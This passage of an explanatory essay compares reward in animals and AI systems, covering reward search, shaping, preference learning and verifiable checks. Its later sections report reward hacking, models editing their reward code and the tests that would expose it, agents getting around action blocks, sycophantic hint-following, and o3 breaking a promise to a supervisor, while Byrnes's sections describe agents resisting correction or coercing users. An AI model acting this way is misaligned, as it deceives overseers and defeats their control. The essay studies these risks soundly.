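A reward that differs from fitness can make up for a weakness in the learner. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues simulated a bird that looked for worms at the ends of three short corridors. Whenever it ate a worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird could not see a worm until it reached the worm's location, and its model of the world did not record which corridors it had just checked.

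The researchers gave the bird a reward for eating and a bonus for novelty, and searched for the best weight for each. The bonus was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. Repeating an action immediately earned 0, and repeating it after ten steps earned 0.9. These are the average results over 10,000 steps:

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten |
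|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

When the bird was rewarded only for eating, it usually got stuck, because its model predicted worms in places where it had found them before. It would have eaten far more by moving at random. Adding a novelty bonus made it check the corridors in turn, even though its model was just as inaccurate.

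Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, compared this bird with one that could remember which corridors it had checked. Over longer runs, the forgetful bird with the novelty bonus ate a worm about every 13 steps, compared with about every 9 for the bird with a memory. The bonus made up for much of the missing memory, but not all of it.

They also varied how far ahead the bird could plan. In this version the bird could see the worm, and it never needed to plan more than eight steps ahead to reach one. A bird that did not plan moved randomly whatever its reward was, while one that planned eight steps ahead behaved optimally when rewarded only for eating. Between these extremes the novelty bonus helped, and in some cases a bird with the bonus did as well as a bird without it that planned two steps further.

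The best bonus depends on what the learner is bad at. In a third world, the bird had to get past a dark room where it could not tell two squares apart. When it was rewarded only for eating, it kept entering and leaving the room on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. Sorg and colleagues added a penalty for being where the bird's predictions had been wrong, and a bonus for trying actions it had seldom tried. The bird then took the long way round and ate 90 worms per 1,000 steps instead of 14.

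The same reward function also worked in a world where a large fan blew the bird away from the worm. The bird caught 78 worms per 1,000 steps there, compared with 81 with a reward tuned to that world and 34 with a reward only for eating. A reward that suits a learner's weaknesses can therefore be useful in more than one environment.

Sorg and colleagues conjecture from these results that a learner with no limits would gain nothing from a modified reward, so a designer could reward it for what the designer wants. The planning experiment supports this in one small world but doesn't prove it. All real learners have limits, and improving one ability may not remove the need for a modified reward. For example, the bird that got stuck in the corridors could plan any distance ahead but had no memory.

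A reward that helps a weak learner could hold back a stronger one. Suppose we give the forgetful bird's reward function to a bird that sees the worm and plans eight steps ahead. This bird doesn't need the novelty bonus, but because the bonus has almost seven times the weight of eating, the bird might wander about collecting it instead of walking straight to its food. If a learner improves, its designer may have to search for the reward function again. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) presents a method that adjusts the reward gradually during the agent's lifetime, so the designer doesn't have to test every candidate over whole lifetimes.

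### Births, deaths and inherited rewards

In the experiments with boxes and worms, a program counted each agent's meals and chose the reward function with the highest score. Animals' reward functions evolved without any such scoring. In 2024 Yuji Kanagawa and Kenji Doya simulated a population in which no program ranked the agents, and those with more energy lived longer and had more children. Each agent inherited its reward function from its parent, with random mutations, and used reinforcement learning to pursue the rewards.

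The rewards began at random values, and a positive reward for food evolved, as expected. The reward for movement sometimes became slightly negative, which makes sense because movement uses energy. At other times it became strongly positive, although this could make the agents too active and less efficient at finding food. When the researchers added poor and poisonous food, the reward for normal food stayed stable but the rewards for the less important foods did not. Selection probably has little effect on a reward that makes little difference to survival, so we shouldn't assume that every evolved reward is close to optimal.

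In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey (2025) lets rewards change as the environment changes. His simulated creatures, called Ents, have to eat, grow and find a mate, and they can collect objects or give things to each other. An Ent's reward is a weighted sum of several components. It inherits the weights from its mother, along with an expectation of how much reward each component will bring. It updates both from its own experience and passes on the updated versions when it becomes a parent.

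Bailey then made survival harder. Although none of the Ents had a reward for surviving, the population gave up a harmful behaviour that its initial rewards had encouraged, did more of a beneficial one, and responded appropriately to new objects.

The Ents' rewards change faster than they would by natural selection because children inherit what their mother learned about rewards. An animal's genes don't record its experience in this way, so the Ents are a better model of how a designer might keep a machine's rewards up to date than of how sweetness became rewarding. The comparison with animals is closer in one respect, since animal parents do influence what their young value through means such as teaching and example.

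### The size of the search

Researchers can search for optimal rewards in these worlds because the worlds are small. Testing 54,000 reward functions for 200 lifetimes of 10,000 steps each takes 108 billion steps, even before trying different learning rates. The box world has only seven situations for a reward function to distinguish. With ten possible values for each situation, there would be ten million functions. Twenty situations would allow 10²⁰, and real animals face far more situations than that. Evolution must have searched a tiny part of the possibilities, starting from whatever rewards an animal's ancestors already had.

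The researchers also decided what a reward could depend on. The search could discover a penalty for thirst because the agent already had a signal for thirst, and a reward for opening boxes because the program already reported whether each box was open. In animals, the sense organs and brain areas that produce such signals also had to evolve. These simulations leave out that evolution and the energy a brain uses.

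A simulation can show that a reward for handling objects can increase fitness in a world where food is inside boxes, but it cannot establish why Harlow's monkeys liked puzzles, because the programmers chose that world. Comparing species provides more direct evidence. In 1966 Stephen Glickman and Richard Sroges gave unfamiliar objects, such as wooden blocks and steel chains, to more than 200 zoo animals. Primates and carnivores investigated the objects most, and reptiles showed little interest. Many primates and carnivores have to search for their food or work to get at it, so the result fits the idea that curiosity evolved where it was useful. However, they also have larger brains for their size than reptiles do, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

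## Where the reward comes from in current AI systems

Most AI developers write a reward function by hand, infer it from behaviour, learn it from people's judgements, or let another program check the agent's work. Singh and colleagues instead searched for one over thousands of simulated lifetimes.

| Source of the reward | Who or what fixes it | When | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Selection among an animal's ancestors | Before birth | Foods and dangers that the ancestors never met |
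| Written reward function | A programmer | Before training, with changes between runs | Whatever the programmer didn't foresee |
| Observed behaviour | The people or animals observed, and the researcher's assumptions about them | After the observations, before training | The difference between what they want and what they do |
| Human preferences | People who compare the agent's outputs | Before training, sometimes with updates during it | Faults and consequences that those people can't see |
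| Automatic check | Whoever writes the test or states the problem | Before training | Everything the test leaves out |

Developers often combine these sources. They first train a large language model to predict text, then usually train it further with both human preferences and automatic checks.

### Rewards that programmers write

If a programmer rewards an agent only for finishing a difficult task, the agent may never finish it by accident and so never learn. A common remedy is to add smaller rewards along the way. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) described a program that had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. The researchers rewarded it for riding towards the goal but at first didn't penalise it for riding away. The program rode in circles near the starting point, because it earned rewards on the part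 of each lap that took it towards the goal.

Skinner avoided this problem when he shaped pigeons because he watched each bird and kept raising the standard for a reward, whereas the bonus for the bicycle stayed the same on every lap.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that an agent cannot exploit in this way:

bonus = γΦ(next) − Φ(now)

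Φ (phi), the potential, is a number that the programmer assigns to each state, such as the negative of the distance to the goal.

Suppose the bicycle starts three steps from the goal, reaching the goal is worth 3, and γ is 0.9. It can ride straight there, or it can circle forever, so that its distance from the goal goes from 3 to 2, 1, 2 and back to 3. A simple bonus might add 1 for every step towards the goal and nothing for the rest. With a potential of minus the distance, the four steps of the circle earn 1.2, 1.1, −0.8 and −0.7 instead. These are the discounted totals:

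| Reward | Ride to the goal | Circle forever |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 2.43 | 0 |
| Goal and simple bonus | 5.14 | 5.52 |
| Goal and potential-based bonus | 5.43 | 3.00 |

The simple bonus makes circling the better plan. The potential-based bonus adds exactly 3 to both plans, so riding to the goal stays ahead by 2.43. We can see why by adding up the bonuses over time:

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) + … = −Φ₀

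Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out. Only the starting state's potential remains, and the agent's choices can't change it.

Keramati and Gutkin's reward for a fall in drive looks similar but lacks the γ in front of the second term. With it, their simulated animals would have earned the same total whatever they did, so they would have had no reason to eat.

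Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added bonus is safe in every environment. A different bonus may be harmless in a particular task, but the programmer has to know something about the task to be sure.

The rule doesn't always speed up learning much. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that it helped a humanoid robot learn only marginally faster. The main advantage was that the size of the bonus mattered less, so the rewards were easier to tune.

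A potential-based bonus also can't repair a bad reward. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a soccer robot that gets a bonus for reaching the ball and may keep collecting it instead of scoring. A potential-based bonus would prevent this because the original reward, for scoring goals, was right. But it would not stop the cleaning robot from tipping out its dust to bin it again, because that robot's main reward is wrong.

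### Rewards inferred from behaviour

A programmer can read a machine's reward function in its code, but nobody can read an animal's reward function directly. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, argued that researchers who want to know whether reinforcement learning is a good model of animals must therefore observe the animals' behaviour and work out what reward, if any, it maximises. He called this inverse reinforcement learning.

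Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell developed methods for inferring a reward function from observed behaviour in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). One of their examples was a foraging bee. Modellers had assumed that nectar was the bee's reward, but a real bee might also take account of the length of the flight, the wind and the risk of meeting a predator. Experiments are needed to find out how much each of these matters to the bee.

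Researchers have since used the method on animals. In a 2018 study cited by AIhub, Shoichiro Yamaguchi and colleagues inferred the rewards of roundworms from how they moved across a surface that was warmer at one end. Well-fed worms acted as if they valued particular temperatures and also took account of whether the temperature was rising or falling. Starved worms avoided the temperature at which they had grown up.

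Engineers use inverse reinforcement learning to train machines from demonstrations. They could instead train the machine to copy the demonstrator's actions, but *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that copied behaviour may become useless after a slight change in the environment. For example, a car that has learned to brake 30 metres before a bend will skid when the road is icy, while one that has learned that leaving the road is bad can work out that it needs to brake sooner.

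Behaviour never identifies a single reward function. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because every plan is then equally good. Potential-based bonuses add to the uncertainty, because an observer watching a bicycle ride straight to its goal can't tell whether it gets a reward only at the goal or some potential-based bonus as well. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Joar Skalse and colleagues work out how much uncertainty remains with different kinds of data. Watching the same person or animal do several tasks can rule out some reward functions.

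The observer also has to assume how behaviour depends on reward, and a wrong assumption can be badly misleading. In Dayan and colleagues' simulation of the pigeons that lost meals by pecking, the bird had learned that waiting was better, but its innate pull towards the light meant that it waited on only 38% of trials. An observer who used the right formula but didn't know about the pull would solve 0.38 = 1/(1 + e^(−5x)), get x = −0.1, and conclude that the bird slightly preferred pecking to waiting.

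People also act on habits, fears and mistaken beliefs. If a machine infers what a smoker wants from the smoker's behavior, it may learn to supply cigarettes to someone who is trying to quit.

### Rewards learned from human preferences

People can often recognise good behaviour that they couldn't demonstrate or define. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which one was better. They trained a neural network to give each clip a score, r, so that the scores fitted people's answers under this rule:

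P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If clip A scores 2 and clip B scores 1, the rule gives a 73% chance that a person will prefer A. The robot then used the scores as its rewards. Nobody had written a definition of a backflip, but the robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so the comparisons can show that one clip is better than another, but not whether either is good.

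Companies train language models in much the same way, using written answers instead of video clips. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to those from an ordinary model more than 100 times its size.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, object that the people who give these ratings judge an action before anyone knows its consequences. An expert can say that a cake recipe looks good, but someone who has eaten the cake knows more. Silver and Sutton argue that this limits what an agent can learn, because it isn't rewarded for strategies that the raters don't appreciate.

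People can recognise many answers they could never have produced, so a network trained on their ratings can learn to reward answers better than the raters could write. But the raters' judgement still limits it. The network learns to give high scores to answers with subtle errors that the raters don't notice, and to flattery if the raters enjoy it.

Companies also use language models for some of the rating. In its 2025 report on the Kimi K2 model, the Chinese company Moonshot AI describes how the model compared its own answers against written criteria when no automatic check was available. People still choose the criteria, but a model that grades itself may overlook the same faults it failed to avoid when answering.

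### Answers that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can check whether the agent has succeeded. It can compare the agent's answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or run the agent's code against a set of tests. Silver and Sutton describe AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned to write proofs in a formal language. It started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians, then generated about 100 million more by trying proofs in a program that checks each step. In 2024 it became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

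In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek used such checks to train a language model to reason. An early version, R1-Zero, got its rewards from simple rules that checked whether the answer was right and in the required format. DeepSeek didn't show it any worked examples of reasoning at this stage. R1-Zero's success rate on a difficult mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%.

R1-Zero learned by comparing several of its own answers to the same question. Suppose it writes eight answers and two are right. The average reward is 0.25, so each right answer scores 0.75 above average and each wrong one 0.25 below. After rescaling these differences, the program makes the model more likely to write answers like the right ones and less likely to write answers like the wrong ones. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that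 question. The average serves as the expected reward, so the model, like the rats in Kamin's experiments, doesn't learn from an outcome that was already expected.

Training with a checker requires a learner that already succeeds sometimes. A program that typed random letters would never write a correct proof, so the checker would always give it 0. Learning to predict text first gives a language model enough knowledge to succeed sometimes. Instincts and innate learning biases give an animal a similar head start.

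DeepSeek did not use a learned model of correct answers for R1-Zero because it had found that an agent could exploit the errors in such a model during long training. A fixed rule is harder to exploit, but it checks less. A test may miss a fault in the code, and a correct final answer may follow from bad reasoning. Even a perfect proof checker can't verify that the formal statement means the same as the original question. When DeepSeek trained the final version of R1, it went back to human preferences to make the model helpful and harmless, since no simple rule can check for either.

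### A machine with built-in costs

In all these methods, people reward an agent for doing what they want. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed something closer to an animal's innate drives. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes an agent that tries to minimize its discomfort. Its designer would fix the causes of discomfort in advance, and neither learning nor later modification could change them.

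The agent's total cost in a state s has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, which measures discomfort now, and TC is a trainable critic that learns to predict discomfort later. The intrinsic cost is itself a weighted sum of separate drives:

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + …

For a robot, LeCun suggests costs for overheating, excessive force on its body and a low battery, which he compares to pain and hunger. Other terms could lower the cost when the robot stands up, explores, spends time with people, receives praise or sees people's joy, and raise it when the robot sees people in pain. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) adds a cost for breaking rules of behaviour that a designer has programmed.

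The agent would also have a world model, which predicts the results of its actions. It could consider several plans, score the predicted outcome of each, carry out the first step of the best one and then plan again. It could therefore consult its reward function before acting, as the rats in the salt experiment seemed to do. Planning this way is also safer than trial and error, because a robot that can predict a fire's heat doesn't have to burn itself to learn about it.

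The drives are fixed, but another part of the agent, the configurator, adjusts their weights to suit the task. Suppose a robot can carry a box by a fast route, which has a penalty of 2 for battery use and 5 for hurting someone, or by a slow route, which has a penalty of 4 for battery use and hurts nobody. If both drives have a weight of 1, the total penalty is 7 for the fast route and 4 for the slow one, so the robot takes the slow route. If the configurator lowers the weight on human pain to 0.2, the fast route's total falls to 3, and the robot takes it instead. A designer who wanted the drive against hurting people to be reliable would therefore have to limit the configurator too.

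LeCun concludes that such machines would inevitably have the equivalent of emotions. Pain would be an immediate intrinsic cost, and fear would be the critic's prediction of a future one. These states would function like emotions but would not necessarily be felt.

The paper proposes a research plan and does not report on a working agent. It gives examples of drives but no formulas for the social ones.

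### Rewards from measured consequences

Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from "grounded rewards", which come from measurements of the world. They list dozens of possible signals, including profit, exam results, energy consumption, hunger and "pleasure/pain". A health assistant's reward might come from the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and the reward for an agent that designs materials might come from the measured strength of those materials.

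In one proposal for using pain as a reward signal, an AI assistant would learn from its user's pain. The user might report how bad a headache is, and the assistant would learn which advice relieves it. A rat learns from its own hunger, whereas the assistant's reward would depend on what someone else reports. That reward would rise if the user said the pain had gone, whether or not it had.

Silver and Sutton accept that no single measurement would make a good general assistant, so they suggest a neural network that selects and combines signals to suit the user's goal. If the user wants to learn Spanish, the reward might be their exam results. The user would also report how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the mix of signals in response.

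This gives the system two levels of learning, as in the simulations by Singh and colleagues, with user satisfaction in place of fitness. Suppose an assistant gets 1 point for every 1,000 steps its user walks and 1 for every hour the user sleeps. It might recommend a two-hour walk at 5 a.m., which adds 12 points for steps and subtracts 2 for lost sleep. The exhausted user complains, and the network raises the value of an hour's sleep to 8 points. The same walk would now lower the total by 4 points, so the assistant stops recommending it.

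Silver and Sutton think this would also make agents safer. If an agent told to make paperclips began using up resources people needed, people would become distressed, and the network would change the reward before the damage became too great. They compare this to the way people revise the targets they set for each other, and say it doesn't guarantee good results. Evolution takes generations to correct an animal's rewards, so a system whose reward could be corrected within days would have an advantage, as long as people could still see the problem and change the reward.

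### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that neither LeCun's proposal nor Silver and Sutton's includes a reward function that would give a very capable agent good motives. His replies are *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) and *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025).

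Byrnes thinks some of LeCun's built-in costs would make a machine harder to control. A robot that dislikes having a low battery has a reason to take control of the charger if people might decide not to recharge it. Pain and curiosity raise the same problem, since people might hurt the robot or give it nothing interesting to do. Leaving out these drives wouldn't be enough, because more power and resources would help an agent with almost any goal.

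The social drives are meant to prevent this, but LeCun doesn't say how to program them, so Byrnes tries to fill in the details. People could watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame for how happy the humans in it look. A neural network could learn to predict the ratings, and the designer could fix that network permanently inside the robot. Byrnes points out that the robot might get excellent scores by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin. It might also make films of happy people to watch, and then discover strange visual patterns that score even better than happy faces.

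LeCun's costs would use the robot's interpretation of a scene, not raw video, so a robot that knew it was watching a film might not make the second mistake. But the part of the robot that interprets scenes keeps learning. If it changes how it represents a happy person, a fixed cost that relied on the old representation may start to measure something else.

Byrnes makes a similar objection to grounded rewards. An agent that gets its reward from a step counter could attach the counter to a paint shaker, or force its user to exercise all day. One that gets its reward from Spanish exams could bribe the examiner. Adding user feedback gives the agent a reason to control the feedback too, by threatening the user if necessary. Byrnes argues that letting the network choose among reward functions with 100 adjustable weights would not help if every setting leads to dangerous behaviour.

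The main disagreement is about whether people could correct a mistake in time. Byrnes accepts that today's programmers can switch an agent off, change its reward and try again, and he expects this to keep working for some time. But an agent that plans well enough would foresee that being corrected would interfere with its current goal, and it might hide what it was doing until nobody could stop it. In their paperclip example, Silver and Sutton assume that people notice the problem while they still have control.

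Byrnes's examples show that an agent could get a high reward by behaving terribly, but not that it would. He illustrates the difference with addictive drugs. Many people never try a drug that they might find intensely rewarding, because they judge the plan by what they have learned to value. Some people with addictions take medicine that blocks the reward. A machine's learned values could also differ from its reward function. This makes disaster harder to predict confidently, but it gives designers little reassurance, because the learned values could turn out either better or worse than they intended.

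Byrnes also excludes current language models from his strongest claims. They take most of their behaviour from human writing, including much of their apparent kindness, while the agents he and Silver and Sutton have in mind would learn almost everything from reward. He thinks language models have started to behave worse in some ways as companies train them more with rewards for performance. One reader of his 2025 post suggested that companies will have to solve such problems anyway, because an agent that cheats isn't very useful. Byrnes agreed that ordinary corrections should work for the cheating seen at that time, but he was talking about much more capable agents.

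### Copying human social drives

Byrnes believes that evolution made kindness, friendship and following social norms rewarding in themselves. He proposes finding out what makes most people care about others and then building something like it into machines, but he doesn't claim to have a reward function that would work.

He gives the example of seeing Ahmed queue for ice cream. An agent without social drives learns that people who queue get ice cream, and will queue only if it wants some. Most people would also feel slightly inclined to do what Ahmed is doing, especially if they admire him. Understanding other people doesn't by itself produce this inclination, since a hunter can understand an animal well and still kill it.

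Byrnes suspects that human social rewards depend on what a person is thinking as well as on what happens to them. If the thought of hurting a friend is itself unpleasant, it can deter someone from doing so even if nobody else would find out. Copying this in a machine would require a reward function that could interpret the machine's plans, which is much harder than reading a step counter. His December 2025 post, *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, called for other researchers to work on this kind of problem.

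The most obvious difficulty, which Byrnes admits, is that nobody knows how these social drives work in the brain. They also don't make people reliably good. People with normal social drives have enslaved and killed one another, and often care far more about their own group than about outsiders. Byrnes hopes programmers could improve on the human balance of drives, for example by weakening the desire for status. Even so, a machine might direct its compassion mainly at teddy bears or other machines.

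Other readers have asked what would stop a group of agents with a drive for admiration from admiring each other all day. Byrnes has only a partial answer, because he doesn't yet understand what stops people from doing this. Another worry is that a sufficiently powerful machine could prevent anyone from undoing its mistakes, whereas each human generation so far has been able to undo some of the mistakes of the one before. Byrnes shares this worry and describes his approach as possibly the least bad option.

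Garcia's experiments with rats and Sorg and colleagues' simulation of a forgetful bird showed that different learners can learn different things from the same reward. Human social rewards evolved in children who learn slowly, depend on adults for years and grow up among people of roughly equal strength. A machine that learned differently, or had far more power than anyone around it, might need different rewards to become as kind as people.

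## When the reward signal and its purpose come apart

Rats drink saccharin because it tastes sweet, even though it lacks the calories that usually come with sweetness. Rewards can also fail when something triggers the signal directly, or when the learner comes to pursue something other than the reward that trained it. All three failures occur in both animals and machines.

### Eggs that are too good

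The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen gave nesting birds a choice between their own eggs and dummies. An oystercatcher tried to sit on a giant egg and ignored its own. Ringed plovers preferred white eggs with black spots to their own brownish ones. Herring gull chicks get food by pecking at the red spot on a parent's bill. In 1950, however, Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck reported that chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a lifelike model of the parent's head.

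Suppose a bird's eggs are always between 6 and 8 centimetres long, and the longer ones are usually healthier. A bird that always chooses the longer egg will choose well. It would choose badly if someone offered it a 20-centimetre egg, but its ancestors never encountered one, so selection could not remove the mistake. Biologists call objects like the 20-centimetre egg supernormal stimuli.

Most of these dummies set off an innate response and didn't teach the birds anything, so they are evidence about inherited preferences more than about reward. Sweetness is closer to an artificial reward signal because it does train behaviour, and people can now buy food far sweeter than most of what their ancestors ate.

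In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and drove the boat in circles there, crashing it and setting it on fire. It never finished the race but scored about 20% more than human players. This is an example of reward hacking, getting a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

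A reward learned from human preferences can fail in the same way as the bird's rule about eggs. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained language models to maximise a learned score, and used a larger model in place of human judges to measure how good the answers really were. When they generated several answers and kept the one with the highest score, true quality followed this formula:

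quality = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the model would normally write, and α and β depend on the learned score. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, quality rises to 2.5 at d = 5, then falls to 0 at d = 10. The learned score predicted quality well for ordinary answers, but less well as answers grew less like those it was trained on.

Language models also exploit tests. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes OpenAI models that reasoned during training about returning "success" without doing the work. It also describes AI agents that used other commands to try to get around a block on certain actions. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that a model's ordinary performance score can stay the same or improve while a hidden shortcut becomes more common.

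### An error that learning cannot cancel

Cocaine and some other addictive drugs raise dopamine directly, as do the brain currents for which Olds's rats pressed levers. In 2004 the neuroscientist David Redish used temporal-difference learning to model what this might do to a learner. Normally, the prediction error shrinks to zero as a reward becomes expected. Redish proposed that a drug adds an amount D to the error and that no expectation can cancel it:

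δ = max(r + γV(next) − V(now) + D, D)

The error after a dose is therefore never smaller than D. Suppose that food and a drug both have an ordinary reward of 10, nothing follows either of them, D is 2 for the drug, and the learner corrects its values by half of each error:

| Number of times taken | Learned value of food | Learned value of the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 12.5 |
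| 10 | 10 | 17.5 |
| 50 | 10 | 57.5 |

Food stops gaining value once the learner expects it, but the drug's value rises by at least 1 with every dose. This would explain why someone might give up more and more for a drug they enjoy no more than before.

The model also predicts that a drug prevents blocking. If cocaine always produces a positive error, rats should learn about a second signal for cocaine even when the first already predicts it. Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this in 2007, and blocking still occurred. In 2014 Aaron Jaffe and colleagues found no blocking in the rats that responded most for nicotine, so the model may describe some animals or drugs better than others.

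Another difficulty is that the theory predicts the drug's value will eventually exceed that of anything else, yet in a 2007 experiment by Magalie Lenoir and colleagues, 94% of rats chose saccharin over cocaine. Redish and colleagues proposed in 2008 that addiction can arise from several faults in decision-making, only one of which is an error that never goes away.

### Changing the score

A program that can edit the code for its own reward can do something similar. Suppose it receives a reward of 1 per step for working and the discount factor γ is 0.9, so working forever has a value of 10. If it rewrites the code to give 100 per step, doing nothing has a value of 1,000. Unlike in Redish's model, the program's prediction errors still shrink to zero as it learns to expect the 100. The ordinary learning rule is enough to make it prefer the altered reward.

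A learner that works by trial and error has to alter its reward once before the reward can strengthen the habit of altering it. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic, led by Carson Denison, tested whether easier forms of cheating could lead a language model to make that first attempt. They rewarded the model for flattering users about politics, and then for editing a checklist to hide that it hadn't finished a task. In the final test, the model could for the first time edit the code that calculated its reward.

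The model changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 700, and in seven of these it also altered the tests that would have revealed the change. A model without the earlier training never changed its reward in 100,000 trials. The rate is low, and the researchers had designed the series of tasks to encourage cheating. But training could make even a rare action common if it earned a very high reward.

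### Running past the coin

Even an accurate and secure reward can train the wrong aim. Rats that had learned to prefer a flavour paired with carbohydrate in their stomachs still preferred it after the carbohydrate stopped. The flavour and the nourishment always came together in training, so the rats' behaviour during training could not show which one they were seeking.

Lauro Langosco and colleagues found the same problem in a video game in 2022. They trained a program by rewarding it for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end. It could still jump over obstacles and avoid enemies, so it had kept its skills. Moving the coin in even a small share of the training levels reduced the problem.

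Brown and Young (2026) studied this on a larger scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on more than 100 task sequences and observed them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. Salient features had an important influence on the agents' behaviour. Similarly, what animals learn depends on both the reward and which signals they notice most.

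Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint such as "Another person suggested D", and the reward depended only on whether the answer was right. They varied how often the hints were correct, from 10% to 90%, and then tested the model on 512 questions with wrong hints. Models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint.

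On an arithmetic question with four options, guessing is right 25% of the time, so copying a person's hint that is right half the time doubles the average reward. A model that is poor at arithmetic may learn to copy more easily than it learns to calculate. Agreeing with people is then correlated with reward, even though the reward is given for correct answers.

### Which traits spread

Soubki and colleagues describe this process with an equation that George Price published in 1970 to track how traits change under natural selection. For a trait that anyone can recognise from the output alone, it is

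ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

T is the average level of the trait in the model's outputs, and s is its level in a particular output. A training step multiplies the probability of that output by ω. The covariance is positive if the outputs that become more likely tend to have more of the trait.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 50 are right. Thirty of the right answers and ten of the wrong ones sound confident. If training rewards only correctness, and makes each right answer 1.2 times as likely and each wrong one 0.8 times as likely, the share of confident answers still rises from 40% to 44% (30 × 1.2 + 10 × 0.8 = 44).

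Soubki and colleagues compare such traits to the long tails of male widowbirds, but the comparison is weak. In the 1982 experiment they cite, Malte Andersson glued feathers onto some males' tails to lengthen them, and those males attracted more mates, so long tails were being selected directly, at least through mating.

The equation needs the probabilities after a training step as well as before it, so it accounts for a change without forecasting it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an attempt to forecast which behaviours will grow, using a model's state before reinforcement learning begins:

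dL/dt ≈ 2κηgπ(1 − π)

L is the logarithm of the odds that the model shows a behaviour, π is the share of outputs that show it, and g is how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. The constant κη sets the speed of learning, and the developers estimated it from a single training run. By this formula, L rises about 25 times as fast for a behaviour in half of all outputs as for one with the same g in 1% of them. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a similar effect, in which training strengthens the strategies that a model already uses.

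This should hold back reward-seeking, in which a model works out what will earn reward and does that. But reward-seeking is useful in almost any task. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, and that enough diversity can make it dominate even if it starts out very rare.

Suppose each useful training step multiplies a strategy's strength by 1.01, ignoring the advantage of being common. After 1,000 steps on one task, a habit suited to that task and a general tendency to seek reward have both grown about 21,000-fold, so whichever began stronger is still ahead. If the same 1,000 steps are split evenly across 100 tasks, each specialised habit gets only ten steps and grows by about 10%. The general tendency still grows about 21,000-fold, and would overtake the habits even if it had started 1,000 times weaker.

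If real training works like this simple model, developers have a problem, because varying the training is also the obvious way to stop a program from running past the coin.

### The grader or the user

Language models usually get their rewards from a grader, an automatic process that scores their outputs. If the grader rewards what users want, a model that aims for a high score behaves just like one that aims to help the user. To tell them apart, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) changed what models believed about their graders.

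Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. For one copy, the documents said that the grader rewarded a compact way of building lists in Python, while users preferred ordinary loops. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. If the first copy then uses the compact form more often than the second, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'. The documents need to describe conflicting preferences because a model trained only on the grader's preference might treat it as the users' preference too.

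Højmark and colleagues tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from successive stages of a training run that included no safety training. They retrained 36 copies of each version to compare four authorities (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law) on three neutral points of coding style. Across 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader more than earlier ones did, whichever authority it conflicted with. Choices between the other authorities changed much less, so the later versions had not simply become more obedient to everyone. The shift toward the grader was clear in some tests but small or uncertain in others.

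They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. This is how often the model broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
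|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

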